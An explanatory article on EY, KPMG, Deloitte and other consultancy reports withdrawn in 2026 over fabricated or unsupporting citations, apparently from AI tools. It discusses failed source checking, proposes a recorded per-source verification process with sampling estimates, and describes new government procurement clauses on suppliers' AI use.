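EY Canada withdrew its study of fraud in customer loyalty schemes in May 2026. Going Concern's *EY Gets Busted and Yeets Cybersecurity Report Littered With AI Hallucinations* reports that 16 of the study's 27 citations were fabricated. National Technology News' *EY withdraws AI-generated cybersecurity report after fabricated citations found* reports that over 70% were fabricated, broken or incorrect. One citation was to a McKinsey report that does not exist, which GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* traced to a blog post from six months earlier. The study also contained a contradiction that an attentive editor could have caught without looking anything up: it gave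 $200 billion as the value of all loyalty points in one place and of unredeemed points in another, although it claimed that at most half go unredeemed.

In June 2026, KPMG withdrew a report on AI agents in customer service. In a second investigation, GPTZero judged only five of the report's 45 citations accurate. Another 28 pointed to real sources but had a wrong title, author or date, and the other 12 were too vague to identify. More seriously, of the 33 sources that GPTZero could identify, 12 supported KPMG's text, seven partly supported it and 14 did not. For one example of a company using AI agents, KPMG cited an article that described human agents.

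Two organisations described in the KPMG report provide some independent confirmation. According to International Accounting Bulletin, the bank UBS told the Financial Times that the claims about it were "factually incorrect", and Swiss Federal Railways called the description of its service "not accurate".

| Report | Who found the fault | What the firm has said about checking |
|---|---|---|
| Deloitte Australia | Christopher Rudge, an academic | A review corrected some errors and missed others |
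| Deloitte Canada | The Independent, a news outlet | It is responsible for the accuracy of its citations |
| EY Canada | GPTZero | It is reviewing why it published the study |
| KPMG | GPTZero | Its guidelines require human checking; it is reviewing what happened |

### Who was supposed to check

*Source checking*, which means opening each cited source to confirm that it exists and supports the claim, failed in all four cases. KPMG already had a rule about this. City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations* reports KPMG's statement that it expects all its people to follow guidelines that include "human oversight to validate content and verify independent sources". KPMG did not say in the statement who should have checked this report, or whether that person did. GPTZero suspects that nobody at KPMG checked the citations, but it is inferring this from the errors.

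When a rule applies to everyone, each person can easily assume that a colleague has done the work. Even naming a report's authors may not prevent this. EY credited its study to two partners and a senior manager, any of whom could have checked its links.

Deloitte Australia is the only one of the four known to have carried out a check. It had also trained its staff and had a policy on telling clients about AI use, but the team did not follow the policy. Companies in the surveys of responsible AI similarly tend to have policies and training before they have working controls.

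### A check that leaves a record

The firm could name one person to check the sources in each report, preferably someone who neither wrote the text nor ran the AI tool. The checker needs enough time and the authority to hold the report back. The check has to cover the final version, because Deloitte's errors entered at the last stage.

The checker opens each source, confirms the author, title and date, finds the passage that supports the claim, and compares any quotation word for word. The checker then records the page, the date and the result. For Carney's article, the checker might write that it exists under a different title, does not support the recommendation and should be removed. If someone later questions the report, the firm can show who checked each source.

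Software can do part of this work. A link checker would have flagged many of EY's references, but it would not have worked on KPMG's endnotes, which lacked web addresses. Even a working link doesn't show that the page supports the claim. GPTZero acknowledges that its own tool also flags genuine sources that it can't find online, so a person has to review the results.

How many sources to check depends on how many are likely to be false. In KPMG's report, someone who opened two references at random would have had about a 99% chance of finding at least one that was inaccurate. A few false references among many good ones are much harder to find. If four of a report's 200 references are false, someone who checks 20 at random will miss all four about 65% of the time. Checking all 200 at ten minutes each would take about 33 hours. At $300 an hour, that would cost about $10,000, less than 1% of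 what Newfoundland paid Deloitte.

The firm should also tell the client which tool it used for which task and who checked the output, not just that it used AI. If the Australian department had known that a chatbot had completed the footnotes, its staff would have known where to look for mistakes.

### How common the problem is

Four reports can't show how often consultancies publish false references. GPTZero found the EY and KPMG cases by automatically searching large firms' public reports, and its accounts of the cases don't include the number of reports it searched. If one in 200 reports contains false references, a firm that publishes 1,000 will almost certainly have at least one for somebody to find. The cases are good evidence that these firms don't reliably prevent false references, but weak evidence that a typical report contains them.

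Later cases have the same limitation. In July 2026 GPTZero reported false citations in four publications by PwC's Middle East firm. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *PwC is the latest Big Four firm caught publishing AI slop* that similar problems had now been reported at all of the Big Four. In November GPTZero flagged 31 citations in three papers linked to Accenture. According to Tech Times UK's *Accenture's AI Report Contained 31 Fake Citations* (2026), Accenture blamed human error for the mistakes in one paper, found no evidence that AI had caused them, and said the other two were not official publications. Checking the sources would have caught false references whether a person or a chatbot wrote them.

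Consultancies' private work may be better or worse than what they publish. Clients who pay for a report have more reason to read it closely than people who download a free one, but outsiders rarely see private reports. The problems in both Deloitte reports came to light only after governments had published them.

### What clients have changed

Professional regulators may not be able to help. Brake reports that Newfoundland's accounting regulator decided in May 2026 that it had no jurisdiction over a complaint about Deloitte, because the firm's consulting arm is a separate company that is not registered with the regulator. Clients therefore have to rely largely on their contracts.

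The Australian government published optional model contract clauses on suppliers' use of AI in March 2025, according to AGS's *Legal update no. 327*, about three months after it had hired Deloitte. The Department of Finance has since added AI terms to its standard documents for hiring consultants, according to an email in its *FOI 25-26/174*. The client must now either refuse or permit the use of AI. If it permits AI, the consultant may use only approved systems and must check their output and keep detailed records. The department's *Management Advisory Services Panel for the Whole of Australia Government User Guide* (2026) warns that a ban on AI could make projects slower and more expensive.

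Under these terms, Deloitte would have broken its contract by using unapproved tools for the citations, whereas at the time it acknowledged breaking only its own policy. A department could also inspect the records, but they would be useful only if an official asked to see them, ideally before paying the final instalment.

Newfoundland's responsible AI policy covered consultants from April 2025, a month before the province published the Deloitte plan. But *Newfoundland and Labrador overhauls procurement after report errors thought to be AI* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that the province's contract with Deloitte dated from 2023 and did not mention AI. The province changed its contract templates ten days after The Independent's story. Bidders must now declare every intended use of AI. *Province updated public procurement process days after Deloitte AI scandal exposed* (Brake, 2026) reports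 that the province can audit that use and order a supplier to switch off AI features. In March 2026, Ontario, Manitoba and British Columbia still had no AI provisions in their procurement documents.

These rules cover only suppliers. Newfoundland's ten-year education plan also contained false citations, and its authors said the errors were probably introduced within government after they submitted their draft.
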